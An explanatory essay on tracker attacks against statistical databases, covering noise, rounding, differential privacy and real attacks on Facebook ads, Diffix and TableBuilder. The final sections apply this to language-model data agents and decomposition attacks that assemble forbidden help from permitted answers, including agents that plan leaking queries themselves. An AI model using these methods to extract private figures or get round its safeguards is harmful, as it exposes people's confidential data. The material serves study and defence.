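A tracker finds a small figure by subtracting one large figure from another, so both large figures must be exact. In the college database, the men and Dodd together earn $119K and the men alone earn $104K, so Dodd earns $15K. If each answer could be wrong by up to 5%, the larger total could be reported as $113K to $125K and the smaller as $99K to $109K. The attacker's figure for Dodd's salary could then be anywhere from $4K to $26K. A 5% error is usually acceptable to a researcher studying the men's pay, but it could make the attacker's figure for Dodd's salary wrong by about three-quarters.

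A small percentage error hides one person more easily in a large database. An error of 1% in a count of 500 is five people, and the attacker is trying to detect one. A designer who makes the answers slightly wrong might therefore permit many more questions than a refusal rule would. The attacker then has to cancel the errors or average them out.

### Answering from a random sample

In 1980, Denning proposed random sample queries, which leave some records out of each answer. When a record matches the user's formula, the system keeps it with a fixed probability *p* and otherwise ignores it. Census agencies already published samples, such as one record in a thousand from the 1960 US census. Denning's samples differ from one formula to the next and contain most of the matching records to keep the answers accurate.

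Suppose the college uses p = 7/8, so that the system leaves out one record in eight on average. It might omit Hayes from "the men and Dodd" and Grady from "the men". The sampled totals are then $101K and $94K. The user multiplies each by 8/7 to allow for the missing records, subtracts, and estimates Dodd's salary at $8K, when it is really $15K. If the system had omitted Hayes from both groups, his absence would have canceled out and the estimate would have been about $17K. The system therefore has to use different samples even when the groups are almost the same.

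The system must also give the same answer whenever anyone repeats a question. If it drew a new sample each time, a user could repeat one question many times and average the answers. Denning's method avoids this by computing the sample from the formula. The system turns each record's identifier into a string of random-looking bits, and each formula into a pattern that fixes some of them. With p = 7/8, the pattern fixes three bits, and the system leaves out every record that matches all three. For example, if the second, third and fifth bits must be 1, 0 and 1, it leaves out a record with the string 11011000.

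For a count of *g* people, the typical error is √(g(1 − p)/p). With p = 0.9375, this is about 2.6 people in a group of 100 and 6.7 in a group of 667. As a share of the group, the error falls from 2.6% to 1%, so researchers get more accurate figures from large groups. But someone using a tracker needs a small absolute error, and the absolute error grows with the size of the group.

Denning tested this on simulated databases with p = 0.9375. She picked people whom a formula could identify uniquely, so the true count was always 1, and attacked them with general trackers that matched about half the records.

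| Records in the database | Average error in the count |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 |

The results agree well with the formula, which predicts average errors of about 2.1, 4.6 and 6.5. When she used trackers to estimate a person's value in a data field, the average error was more than four times the true value. Ordinary counts of more than 200 people in the largest database were wrong by only about 1%.

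Sampling doesn't replace the size rule. If the probability p of including each record in the sample is 0.9375, the system would include a lone record 15 times out of 16, so a direct question about one person would usually get a revealing answer. Denning therefore recommended either keeping a minimum group size or using a smaller p for small groups.

### Rounding

Rounding takes less work, because the system computes the exact answer and changes only the result. In systematic rounding, it returns the nearest multiple of a base *b*. With b = 5, an answer of 25 means the true count is between 23 and 27. The same question always gets the same answer, so repeating it reveals nothing new.

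But the rounded answers can contradict each other in ways that expose the exact ones. Denning gives an example, based on work by Achugbue and Chin, in which four groups with no members in common have rounded figures of 15, 10, 15 and 20, and a combined rounded figure of 70. The largest true values that fit the four figures are 17, 12, 17 and 22, which add up to 68. The smallest true total that rounds to 70 is also 68. So every group must have its largest possible value, and the user knows all five figures exactly.

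Trackers are a more dependable way around systematic rounding. In the earlier table of 165 records, the exact counts were 8 for the padded group and 7 for the padding alone, which round to 10 and 5. The difference of 5 is wrong, but because the rounded counts differ, the user knows that at least one record combines a2 with b4. If the padding had contained six records, both counts would have rounded to 5 and the user would have learned nothing.

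One extra person causes a jump for one in five padding sizes, so a user who tries 20 paddings of unrelated sizes has about a 99% chance of seeing a jump if the person is there. He can test for any trait this way, by checking whether someone who fits his description and has the trait ever causes a jump.

Random rounding has no fixed point where answers switch from rounding down to rounding up. With b = 5, the system rounds 7 up to 10 with probability 2/5 and down to 5 with probability 3/5, so the answers average 7. Denning and Schlorer found random rounding somewhat less vulnerable than systematic rounding to both kinds of attack. It can still reveal exact counts when a table includes a total. If four cells show 10, 20, 10 and 20 and their total shows 80, the cells can contain at most 14 + 24 + 14 + 24 = 76. The true total must be at least 76, so the cells must contain exactly 14, 24, 14 and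 24.

An agency can prevent such contradictions with controlled rounding, which chooses the rounded figures together so that they add up. Denning and Schlorer considered it attractive for published tables but thought it took too much computation to apply to each query. Random rounding, like sampling, must make the same random choice when a query is repeated, because otherwise a user could average the answers.

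### Averaging over wordings, subgroups and trackers

If the noise depends on the formula, a user can get different noise for the same group by rewriting the formula. For example, "women" and "people who are not men" select the same records but produce different samples. Reducing all equivalent formulas to one standard form would prevent this, but Denning notes that it is intractable for formulas in general. It is easy if the query language allows only AND, which is one reason she and Schlörer favored that restriction.

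Denning calculated that a user who wants to estimate the size of a group of *g* people to within one person, with 95% confidence, needs answers to about 15g(1 − p)/p wordings of the question. For a group of 100, this means 1,500 answers at p = 0.5, but only 100 at p = 0.9375. Salaries take more answers. For a database of 20,000 people and a tracker that matches half of them, she estimated that finding a typical salary to within 10% would take more than 85,300 answers at p = 0.9375 and 1.28 million at p = 0.5.

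She thought these numbers were high enough to stop an attack by hand but not one by computer. At ten questions a second, a program would ask all 85,300 in less than two and a half hours.

Schlörer suggested computing the sample from the records in the group, so that every wording of a question would get the same answer. The user can still split the group. For example, he can estimate the number of women by adding the women in computer science to the women outside it, or the female professors to the other women. Each split uses new samples and gives another estimate of the same number. Denning concluded that the system might have to monitor its users to detect this.

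An attacker can get still more estimates by using different trackers. At k = 2, the college database has 1,674 general trackers. Since T and NOT T lead to the same four questions, these give 837 separate ways to calculate Dodd's salary. They use different groups, so the system can't detect the attack by checking whether two formulas select the same people.

In Denning's database of 1,000 records, the typical error from one tracker is about 8 people. To tell a count of 1 from 0 or 2, the user needs to reduce the typical error to about 0.25, so that rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right answer about 95% of the time. Averaging *m* independent estimates divides the error by √m, so the user needs about 1,070 trackers. Each tracker takes two questions if the user already knows the size of the database.

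### Noise that stays attached to a record

A designer can defeat averaging by permanently changing the stored values. If the college records Dodd's salary as $17K, every tracker will give $17K. But everyone else's salaries and errors appear in both totals and cancel out, so Dodd's only protection is the $2K error in her own record. Making that error large enough to protect her may spoil the data for other uses, such as payroll.

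In general, noise that protects better against averaging protects less well against subtraction. Suppose each answer has a typical error of $10K. If the errors are independent, the difference between two answers has a typical error of about $14K, but averaging can reduce it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, they mostly cancel, and the difference has a typical error of only $4.5K. *Disclosure limitation using autocorrelated noise* describes the same tradeoff between independent noise, which makes repeated questions very risky, and fully repeated noise, which increases the risk from trackers.

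Duncan and Mukherjee analyzed the choices between these extremes in *Optimal Disclosure Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases* (2000). They worked out the attacker's best strategies and when partly correlated noise is better than either extreme. They also worked out when combining noise with refusals protects better than using either alone, and applied the analysis to Ohio data from the 1990 census. They traded the amount and accuracy of the released data against the risk, so their result is a best compromise for a given level of risk.

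L. L. Beck's 1980 design, described in Denning's 1982 book, comes closer to resisting both attacks. The system adds several layers of error to the values in each sum. One layer changes with every question, another after every three, another after every nine, and so on. The layers that change often add error to each subtraction, and those that change rarely leave an error in Dodd's value that persists through long runs of questions. With *m* layers, the number of questions needed for an attack grows as 3<sup>m</sup>, but the typical error grows only as √m.

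With twenty layers, an attacker would need about 3.5 billion questions, but the errors in the answers would be about 4.5 times as large as with one layer. Beck's simulations supported the claim that such a system could withstand billions of questions and still give reasonably accurate statistics. His analysis covers attacks that combine answers linearly, including trackers and averaging. However, the system has to count the questions it has answered to know when to change each layer.

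### How much noise a database needs

In 2003, Dinur and Nissim studied a database of *n* records, each containing one yes-or-no value, in which a user may ask how many records in any set contain a "yes". They proved that if the errors in the answers are small compared with √n, a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct almost the whole database, however the noise is added.

The user asks about many random sets, each including about half the records, then looks for a list of values that fits every answer to within the permitted error. Suppose the database has a million records and no answer is wrong by more than 10. A list that is wrong about 10,000 people would typically miss the true count of a random set by about 50. It may fit a few answers by luck, but almost certainly not all of them. A list that fits them all is therefore almost certainly right about nearly everyone, and the user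 can find one in a practical amount of time.

For a million records, √n is 1,000. An error of that size barely affects a count of half a million, but it makes a count of 500 useless. A user with unlimited computing power could overcome even larger errors, unless they were proportional to the number of records.

The amount of noise needed depends on how many questions the user can ask, so a designer who wants small errors has to limit the number of answers. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004), Dwork and Nissim say the alternative to heavy noise is to keep the total number of questions well below the number of records. They thought this was becoming more realistic as databases grew.

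### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes this limit precise by measuring how much each answer could reveal about one person. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the definition in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), calling it "ε-indistinguishability". They named Denning's work as the closest in spirit to their own among the older methods.

Take two databases that differ in only one record, for instance the college's real database and one in which Dodd has a different salary. A system satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every possible series of answers,

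|ln(P<sub>1</sub>/P<sub>2</sub>)| ≤ ε,

where P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of getting those answers from the two databases. The number ε is the privacy loss. With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

To keep the privacy loss within ε, the system adds random noise in proportion to the query's sensitivity, which is the most that changing one record could alter the true answer. A count has a sensitivity of 1. Dwork and colleagues draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of an error *y* is proportional to e<sup>−|y|/λ</sup>. The scale λ equals the sensitivity divided by ε, so a count with a loss of 0.1 needs a scale of 10. The typical error (the standard deviation) is √2 times the scale, or about 14 people.

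The typical error is the same for a group of 50 as for a group of 500,000, so large databases can give useful answers with a small privacy loss. The college's database is too small for this. If salaries could range from $0 to $25K, a salary total with a privacy loss of 0.1 would have a typical error of about $354K, which is more than the whole payroll of $194K.

Privacy losses add up over a series of questions. If each of two answers can change the probabilities by a factor of e<sup>0.1</sup>, the two together can change them by a factor of e<sup>0.2</sup>. Dwork and colleagues proved that this holds even if the user chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. They describe ε as a "privacy budget" that the questions use up.

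Some sets of questions have a smaller privacy loss than their number suggests. Changing one record can lower one cell of a table by 1 and raise another by 1, but it can't affect the remaining cells. With noise of scale 10, a complete table of counts therefore has a loss of 0.2, however many cells it has.

### A tracker against a privacy budget

If the system adds new Laplace noise of scale 10 to every count, each answer has a variance of 200. A general tracker combines four answers, so its result has a variance of 800 and is typically wrong by about 28 people. That error is too large for one tracker to show whether Dodd has a particular trait.

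To reduce the error to 0.25, the user must divide the variance by 12,800, which means averaging about 12,800 independent trackers, or 51,200 questions. Each question adds 0.1 to the privacy loss, so the total is 5,120, which amounts to no protection. A cap of 1 on the total would stop him after ten questions. He could complete two trackers with those, and their average would still have an error of 20.

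He can attack more efficiently, but the cap still stops him. If he pads with a group he knows excludes Dodd, each estimate takes two answers, and he needs 12,800 questions. If the system has no size rule, he can ask about Dodd directly and needs only 3,200 questions, for a loss of 320. Using a tracker is now a disadvantage because every extra answer adds noise.

The guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. Suppose a user knows every other record and thinks Dodd is as likely as not to have a criminal conviction. With a total privacy loss of 1, no series of answers can make the user more than about 73% sure either way.

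The cap is a history-based rule like the audit, but the system needs to keep only a running total of losses instead of a matrix of past answers. It can calculate each loss from the question without looking at the records, so a refusal reveals nothing about them. All users have to share one total, as they do the audit's matrix. Otherwise, 5,120 accounts with a cap of 1 each could together ask the 51,200 questions. Every honest question therefore permanently reduces how much more the system can answer from those records.

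## Have such attacks worked against systems in use?

Dodd's college is invented, but researchers have since used the same methods to learn facts about real people from Facebook's advertising system. They have also defeated the protections of Diffix, a commercial query system, and of TableBuilder, which produces tables from the Australian census. They carried out the attacks on these last two systems using copies, test installations or artificial data.

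### Advertisements aimed at one person

In 2010, Facebook advertisers could choose an audience by traits such as age, sex, college and employer, much as a database user writes a formula. Facebook then reported how many people had seen the ad. *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (Korolova, 2011) describes using these reports to learn the age of a friend who had hidden it from everyone.

Korolova knew the friend's workplace and college, and nobody else at that workplace had attended that college. She created several identical advertisements for women who fit this description, each aimed at a different age from 33 to 37. Only the one for 35-year-olds reached anybody, so the friend was 35. The advertisements cost a few cents. The same method revealed the sexual orientation of a woman who had shared it only with her Facebook friends, who did not include Korolova.

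The attack on Facebook worked like Hoffman and Miller's attack on Richard Roe, except that it counted people who saw an advertisement instead of matching records. It needed no tracker, because Facebook did not yet discourage small audiences. Korolova reported the problem on July 13, 2010. A week later, Facebook began suggesting a broader audience when an advertiser's estimated audience was below about 20 people, a mild form of the size rule.

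Korolova argued, without testing it, that padding would defeat the new limit. An attacker could create more than 20 fake accounts with the same known traits as his target. The audience would then be large enough, and he could subtract the views from his own accounts. In the college database, the user could pad only with existing records, but anyone can add an account to a social network. Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018) later showed that an advertiser could still direct an advertisement at one person without that person knowing.

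### Trackers against Facebook's audience sizes

Facebook later let advertisers upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers. It matched each list to accounts, formed an audience from them and reported the audience's approximate size. Advertisers could also build an audience from a website's visitors by putting Facebook's code on the site. Such an audience needed at least 20 people before anyone could advertise to it, but Facebook let advertisers combine smaller audiences and exclude one from another.

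Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, in *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting*, studied these features in early 2017. ("PII" stands for personally identifying information.) They found that Facebook rounded the number of active users in an audience to a multiple of 10 if it was below 1,000. They then used the rounded figures to find out whether a particular person had visited a website:

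1. The attacker pads the audience of visitors with unrelated people, one at a time, until the reported size rises, for example from 930 to 940. The audience is now just above a rounding boundary.
2. He excludes the target, whom he identifies by her email address, and looks at the size again.

| Audience | Reported size if she visited | Reported size if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and padding | 940 | 940 |
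| Visitors and padding, without the target | 930 | 940 |

This is strictly an individual tracker, with a mask. A is the group of visitors, B is the target alone, and T = A AND NOT B is all the other visitors. The attacker compares COUNT(A OR mask) with COUNT(T OR mask), as Schlörer's users did. He only needs to choose a mask size at which rounding turns a difference of one person into a difference of 10.

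The researchers tried this on 40 volunteers, 20 of whom had visited their test page. They correctly identified all 20 who had not visited and 18 of the 20 who had. The other two had browser extensions that blocked Facebook's code, so Facebook never added them to the audience.

A second attack found a person's phone number from her email address. Facebook would report how many people two uploaded lists had in common if each list matched at least 1,000 accounts, and it rounded the answer to steps of 5% of the smaller list. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the target's number begins with 2. If every entry matches an account, he can use these two lists:

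- 1,949 unrelated people, and every possible phone number that begins with 2;
- the same 1,949 people, 50 others, and the target's email address.

The second list has 2,000 people, so Facebook rounds to the nearest 100. If the target's number begins with 2, the lists share 1,950 people and the reported figure is 2,000. Otherwise they share 1,949 and the figure is 1,900. The 1,949 people are the padding in a union tracker, and the attacker repeats the test for each digit in each position. In practice some entries match no account, so the researchers found the rounding boundary by uploading lists of increasing length.

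They recovered the phone numbers of 19 out of 22 volunteers, 11 of the 14 in Boston and all eight in France. Of the other three, one had never given Facebook a phone number and two had given more than one. Uploading the lists of possible numbers took up to a week, but the attacker could reuse the lists for any number of people, and each successful attack then took less than 20 minutes.

Other platforms set higher minimums at the time, such as 500 people at Twitter and 1,000 at Google. Venkatadri and colleagues did not test these, but they pointed out that an attacker would only need more padding. They also doubted that random noise would help much. If Facebook added a random number from 0 to 19 to each audience size instead of rounding it, an attacker could read the sizes of two audiences about 45 times each and tell with 99% confidence whether they differed.

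The phone attack worked because Facebook recognized that an email address and a phone number belonged to the same person and counted that person once. Venkatadri and colleagues proposed a different repair, which was to count the two entries separately so that the overlap would no longer reveal that they belonged together. They report that Facebook acknowledged the flaw and adopted a variant of this proposal.

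### Diffix

Diffix sits between an analyst and a confidential database. Its developers promised accurate answers to an unlimited number of questions, and Aircloak, the company behind it, reported working with partners such as Telefonica and Cisco. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) attacked a version they had built from the developers' published description.

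Diffix withheld counts below a threshold that varied around 4 and added noise to the rest. Each condition in a question, such as "age 37", contributed two pieces of noise. One depended only on the condition, and the other also depended on which people matched the whole question. The same question always produced the same noise.

Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in his ZIP code and wants to find out whether he has HIV. He asks for two counts:

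- people in the ZIP code who do not have HIV;
- people in the ZIP code who do not have HIV and are not 37.

If Bob doesn't have HIV, he is only in the larger group, and the true counts differ by 1. If he does, he is in neither group, and the two groups are identical. The questions therefore form an individual tracker, which would reveal whether Bob has HIV if the answers were exact.

The noise is large enough to hide a difference of 1, but the amount left after subtracting one answer from the other can indicate whether the two groups are identical. If they are, most of their noise is identical too and cancels out, whereas most of it remains if Bob is in only one group. For an attacker who knows five traits, the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of about 1.4 if Bob has HIV and about 3.5 if he doesn't. A difference of 6 would therefore be strong evidence that Bob does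 not have HIV, even though the true counts can differ by at most 1.

The attacker can repeat the test, leaving out a different trait each time. On four data sets, this attack was correct for 64% to 69% of the people it could single out, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Gadotti and colleagues then improved the attack by adding redundant conditions. In a question about ZIP code 48828, for example, the condition "not in ZIP code 10001" excludes nobody but adds new noise. The attacker adds one such condition to both questions, subtracts the answers, and repeats this with other redundant conditions. The difference stays almost the same if the two groups are identical, because the new noise cancels every time, but it varies widely if Bob is in only one group.

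| Data | Records | Traits known to the attacker | Secrets inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census extract | 30,162 | 10 | 87.0% |
| Credit card applications | 690 | 15 | 97.0% |
| Larger US census file | 199,523 | 40 | 91.6% |
| Simulated phone records | 2,000,000 | 6 | 91.3% |

The percentages count people for whom the attack gave no answer as failures. Few attackers would know 40 traits about someone, but with only six, the attack was still correct for 93% of the people in the credit card data. To check whether the attack was merely predicting the secret from the other traits, the researchers replaced the secrets in the smaller census extract with random values, and it worked just as well.

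The attack took a median of 304 questions per person. A shorter version, with at most 32 questions, produced an answer for 55% of the people, and 92% of those answers were correct. A cap on questions would therefore have to be very low to prevent the attack.

Diffix's developers acknowledged the original attack but replied that real data seldom met its conditions. Gadotti and colleagues developed the stronger version afterwards. Neither test involved a customer's system, so the results apply to the published method but not necessarily to every installation.

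Aircloak's production software failed against a method other than a tracker. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked it in a test environment with a real data set, as part of Aircloak's program inviting people to look for flaws. They used the method from 2003 that reconstructs a database from slightly noisy counts of many random groups.

That method requires the attacker to choose who is in each group. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version of the system, states that users of that version cannot do this. It still discusses a variant of the attack for databases with a text column of random characters, such as identification codes. An attacker who knows everyone's code could use parts of the codes to select people more or less at random.

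### TableBuilder

TableBuilder is an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) that lets users design their own tables of census data. It replaces very small counts with 0 and changes other counts by at most a few people. If two questions select the same people, it adds the same noise to both answers, as Schlörer had suggested for random samples.

An older attack, the John Doe method, works despite the noise because identical groups always get identical answers. Suppose a user knows that all but one member of a group have a certain trait, and wants to find out whether the last member has it too. He asks for the size of the group and then for the number in it who have the trait. If the answers differ, the two questions selected different people, so the last member must lack the trait.

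Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, removed the noise without knowing anything about anyone in the data. Suppose a user wants the exact population of a town and can sort its residents into 12 occupations. There are 2,047 ways to divide the 12 occupations into two sets. Each division gives the user two noisy counts that add up to the population plus two errors. The errors are new each time because each set contains different people.

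If each count is off by at most 2, and every error is equally likely, the sum of two counts has a typical error of 2. Averaging the sums from 200 divisions reduces this to about 0.14, so the whole number nearest the average is almost certainly the true population.

A user can recover a count that TableBuilder has replaced with 0 by combining the small group with larger ones, finding the exact total by averaging, and subtracting the exact total for the larger groups alone. This subtraction is a union tracker, and the averaging provides the exact answers it needs.

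Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on artificial data, through a program protected by the same noise method. Six of the 107 categories in the data held between one and four people, so few that the program suppressed their counts. With 50 divisions per category, they recovered 104 of the 107 counts exactly, including all six suppressed ones. With 200 divisions, they recovered all 107. More noise slowed the attack but did not stop it. On a file of 32,561 US census records, with noise of up to 5, they recovered 93% of the counts by age using 250 divisions for each.

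The researchers did not try the attack on the Australian census, for ethical reasons. TableBuilder's users work through a web page, so a real attacker would have to enter the questions by hand or write a script. The ABS acknowledged that the attack applied to its tool and told them it would limit the number of questions per user, give unregistered guests only highly aggregated data and monitor its usage logs.

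Asghar and Kaafar welcomed tighter access but doubted these measures would be enough. Their results suggested that 100 questions could remove most of the noise from a count, so a safe limit would leave honest users with very few questions. They also thought it would be very hard to recognize an attack in the logs.

### Minimum group sizes today

Services that let companies analyze shared customer data still use minimum group sizes. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, offers its partners ready-made analyses of such data. Instacart's *Privacy protection* gives a standard minimum of 100 users, which applies separately to each period when an analysis compares periods. Whether a partner could get around this minimum by subtraction depends on how freely the analyses let it choose groups.

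Google tries to prevent subtraction attacks in Ads Data Hub, a service for querying advertising data. According to Google's *Privacy checks*, the service requires a minimum number of users in each row of a result and limits how often a customer can access the same piece of data. It also runs "difference checks", which compare a new result with the customer's earlier ones and with other rows of the same result.

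These checks examine which users the results share, not just how many users each contains. Google says the service may withhold a result that shares many users with an earlier one, even if both report the same number of users or come from different campaigns. Two results of equal size are acceptable if they share no users. The rule uses the history of earlier results to address the weakness that tracker attacks exploit.

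Ordinary work can also trigger the checks, a drawback that Denning and Schlorer saw in limits on overlap. The service compares each new result with earlier ones, so if someone runs the same report twice and the underlying data has changed slightly in between, the service may withhold part of the later result.

Customers can avoid this by choosing noisy answers. According to Google's *Noise injection*, the service then limits the influence of unusually large values, adds random noise to each total and leaves out rows with too few users. The minimum is about 20 users for data on who saw an ad and about 10 for clicks and purchases. Google says the noise makes the difference checks unnecessary and allows smaller groups than the ordinary mode does. Both modes therefore combine a minimum group size with other protections.

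### Has anyone stolen data with a tracker?

No publicly documented case appears to exist of someone using a tracker to steal data from a live system. The known successes are demonstrations by researchers, who reported the flaws to the operators. Venkatadri and colleagues, for instance, tested their attacks on friends and relatives who had already given them the email addresses and phone numbers involved.

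A tracker attack might leave little evidence. The user asks questions that the system allows, receives totals that it gives to anyone, and subtracts them on his own computer to reveal the confidential figure, so the log contains only normal requests. In an ordinary break-in, by contrast, someone enters a system without permission or copies files.

Victims are even less likely to notice. In the attacks by Venkatadri and colleagues, they would have seen nothing, because the attacker never had to contact them, show them an advertisement or pay Facebook. Korolova did run more than 30 advertising campaigns, for less than $10 in total, but aroused no suspicion. Someone whose salary or illness becomes known would probably suspect a colleague or a leaked file before a published statistic.

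Operators may not look for victims, or may not say what they find. In 2019, the Canadian news site The Tyee reported a security hole in Facebook's tool for showing ads to uploaded lists of people. The tool by then had a documented minimum audience of 100 people. Facebook did not reply when asked whether it would notify anyone advertisers had targeted through the hole.

It is also possible that such thefts are rare. A tracker recovers one refused figure at a time, and the attacker still has to link that figure to a name. A criminal who wants thousands of complete records would usually do better to steal a password or a copy of the database. Trackers suit someone, such as an employer, a relative or a journalist, who has access to the statistics and is interested in a particular person. Such an attacker would have little reason to reveal how they got the information.

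## What carries over to a language model that judges each prompt alone?

Some companies now put a language model between their users and a database. A user asks a question in ordinary English, and the model writes the formal query, runs it and reports the result. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems data agents and reports tests of six, including commercial ones from Databricks and Google's BigQuery. The owner of a data agent can replace the size rule with a plain-language instruction, such as "never reveal one person's salary".

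### A language model in front of the college's table

Suppose the college gives a model this instruction and the model follows it perfectly. It refuses to say what Dodd earns, however the user words the question. But it tells the user in one conversation that the women earn $90K in total, and in another that the women who are not computer science professors earn $75K. Neither answer states anyone's salary, but the difference between them is Dodd's $15K, as in the first tracker attack.

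Better judgment of each prompt would not solve this. The model might flag the second question as oddly specific, but the user can instead ask for the salary totals for the statistics department and for its men, then subtract to find Flynn's salary. Neither request would look unusual, since a department head might routinely ask for either total.

A rule that judges each prompt alone amounts to a fixed list of prompts that the model will answer. The list protects Dodd only if nobody could work out her salary by combining the answers to all the prompts on it. The college could draw up such a list. For example, the list could consist of the total salaries for each sex, department and position, since those eight sums expose nobody. The college could add more prompts, but it would have to check each one against everything already on the list. If the model's decisions vary from one attempt to the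 next, the list includes every prompt that the model answers even occasionally.

Denning and colleagues concluded in 1979 that a system cannot guarantee both complete secrecy and exact answers about any group a user chooses.

Wang and colleagues describe the same attack on tax records, using two permitted totals that differ by one taxpayer. They tried two forms of this kind of attack, 25 times each on every system. In one form, the attacker asked the series of questions himself. In the other, he gave the agent a single broad task, and the agent planned the queries and combined the results.

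| System | Success when the attacker asks the questions | Success when the agent plans them |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |

The subtraction always works, so the low success rates must have other causes. One open-source agent often failed to connect to the database. Databricks' agent blocked most attempts to break its rules and often cited the policy it was following. In one open-source agent, attacker-led questioning succeeded between 16% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so small differences mean little. An attack counted as a success if it had any unauthorized effect.

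A model given the earlier questions may still fail to detect what their answers would reveal together. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models, given a database's confidentiality rules and the conversation so far, could detect when another answer would break a rule. One rule let users see students' names or their learning disabilities, but not both together. GPT-4o, by now an old model, detected 92% of the attacks that used complementary groups but only 50% of those that drew inferences from aggregate figures. A smaller model that the researchers trained on such attacks detected 80% of the aggregate ones, but it also rejected about 16% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

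### What the attack needs

A tracker works under three conditions:

- the system judges each question without regard to earlier ones;
- the user can combine the answers;
- the permitted answers together determine the forbidden one.

An audit removes the first condition, noise weakens the second and fixed groups remove the third.

The same conditions can apply to requests for knowledge or help. In a decomposition attack, a user gets forbidden help from a language model by combining its answers to requests that are each permitted. For example, a school's tutoring model might be allowed to explain anything but not to write pupils' essays. A pupil could ask for an outline in one conversation, evidence on each point in several others, and advice on wording in the rest, then put the pieces together.

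The tutoring model can see the whole current conversation, so it need not judge each prompt there alone. But the pupil can start a new conversation or divide the requests among several companies' models. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that a filter cannot take account of parts that a user obtained in separate contexts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a monitor that reads the context of every agent (every AI program involved in a task). Such a monitor would help, but in practice the agents may belong to different parties with separate safety systems.

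An attacker can also combine a model's answers, although text can't be summed like salaries. Glukhov and colleagues describe a forbidden text as a set of permitted parts and a structure that joins them. Computer programs fit this description well, because programmers routinely build them from functions that different people wrote for other purposes.

It is harder to tell whether permitted answers determine the forbidden one for a language model than for a database. Theorems about trackers answer this question for databases under stated conditions, but no comparable theorem covers everything a person might ask a language model. Glukhov and colleagues point out that, for forbidden texts in general, the parts must give the user something he lacks. The tutoring model will write any letter of the alphabet, so in a trivial sense it already supplies every essay, but a pupil who knows how to order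 the letters already has the essay.

Formal work shows that harmless parts can combine into a harmful whole, but not how often they do. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone. This happens when one capability requires two others at once and each agent has only one of the two. The proof uses a deliberately minimal example with three capabilities.

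*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* contains a related argument, which four of the college's totals can illustrate. The women's total and the total for the men plus Dodd are harmless together. So are the men's total and the total for the women who are not computer science professors. Any list of approved answers that allows every harmless pair must therefore include all four totals. But that list also allows someone to get both the women's total and the total for the women who are not computer science professors, which together reveal Dodd's salary.

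### Where help differs from sums

Dodd's salary is a single number that can be calculated from two exact totals. The tutoring model protects something less definite, since many different essays would earn the same mark. This makes the parallel less exact, because nobody can prove that a given set of answers amounts to an essay. It also makes an attack easier in one respect, because an essay with a weak paragraph may still pass, whereas an estimate of Dodd's salary that is $10K off is nearly worthless.

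A language model can also give wrong or incomplete answers, and an answer assembled from more parts is more likely to contain an error. If each of ten parts has an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. A user who doesn't know the subject may not notice which part is wrong. These errors offer less protection as models become more accurate, or when the user can check the result, as a programmer does by running a program, or compare answers from several models.

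The user must know how to split the task and join the parts. An attacker using an individual tracker needs similar knowledge. The general tracker, which works for any target, has no obvious counterpart here, because the outline of one essay helps little with the next.

A database system of the 1970s would not have designed a tracker for its user, but the user of a language model may not have to do the splitting himself. Glukhov and colleagues note that he might learn the structure from the model. The data agents that planned their own queries did both the splitting and the joining.

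Much of what a language model refuses to explain is available elsewhere, which is seldom true of a colleague's salary. A successful attack therefore does less harm, because the user might have found the answer anyway. But the same outside sources can also serve as preknowledge, filling gaps in what the model provides so that the user needs fewer permitted answers.

Unlike the size rule, a model can also take a user's apparent purpose into account. If a pupil says he wants to hand in the model's work as his own, the model can refuse even an innocent-looking question. But a careful user won't state his purpose, and a request for the women's payroll looks the same whether it comes from a researcher studying equal pay or from someone trying to work out Dodd's salary.

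The best reason to expect more from a language model than from the college's database is that some harmful tasks may have an essential part with few innocent uses. A model that always refused that part would block the whole task, even if it judged every prompt alone. The attack on the college's database has no such part, because hundreds of general trackers can reveal Dodd's salary and each total has honest uses. Harmful tasks may differ in this respect, and Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical risk needs to be assessed case by case.

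### Measuring what permitted answers reveal

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an attacker learns from a model, even if every output is acceptable. Most safety tests instead count how often the attacker gets the model to produce a forbidden output. In the paper's experiments, a small model splits a forbidden question into parts, sends them to a larger model and combines the replies.

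Let p<sub>0</sub> be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before the exchange, and p<sub>1</sub> the probability he gives it afterwards. The leakage is

p<sub>1</sub> × ln(p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>).

If an attacker's confidence in the right answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 1.98. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the leakage is about 0.02, although his confidence has again grown ninefold. Glukhov and colleagues include the factor p<sub>1</sub> because an attacker who still thinks the right answer is unlikely is less dangerous.

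They then average the leakage over the replies that the system might give. A system meets their standard for single questions if this expected leakage never exceeds a limit ε, whatever the attacker asks and whichever of a specified set of prior beliefs he holds. For *k* questions in separate conversations, they prove that

total leakage ≤ kε + dependence.

The dependence term measures how much each reply reveals about the earlier ones to someone who already knows the forbidden answer.

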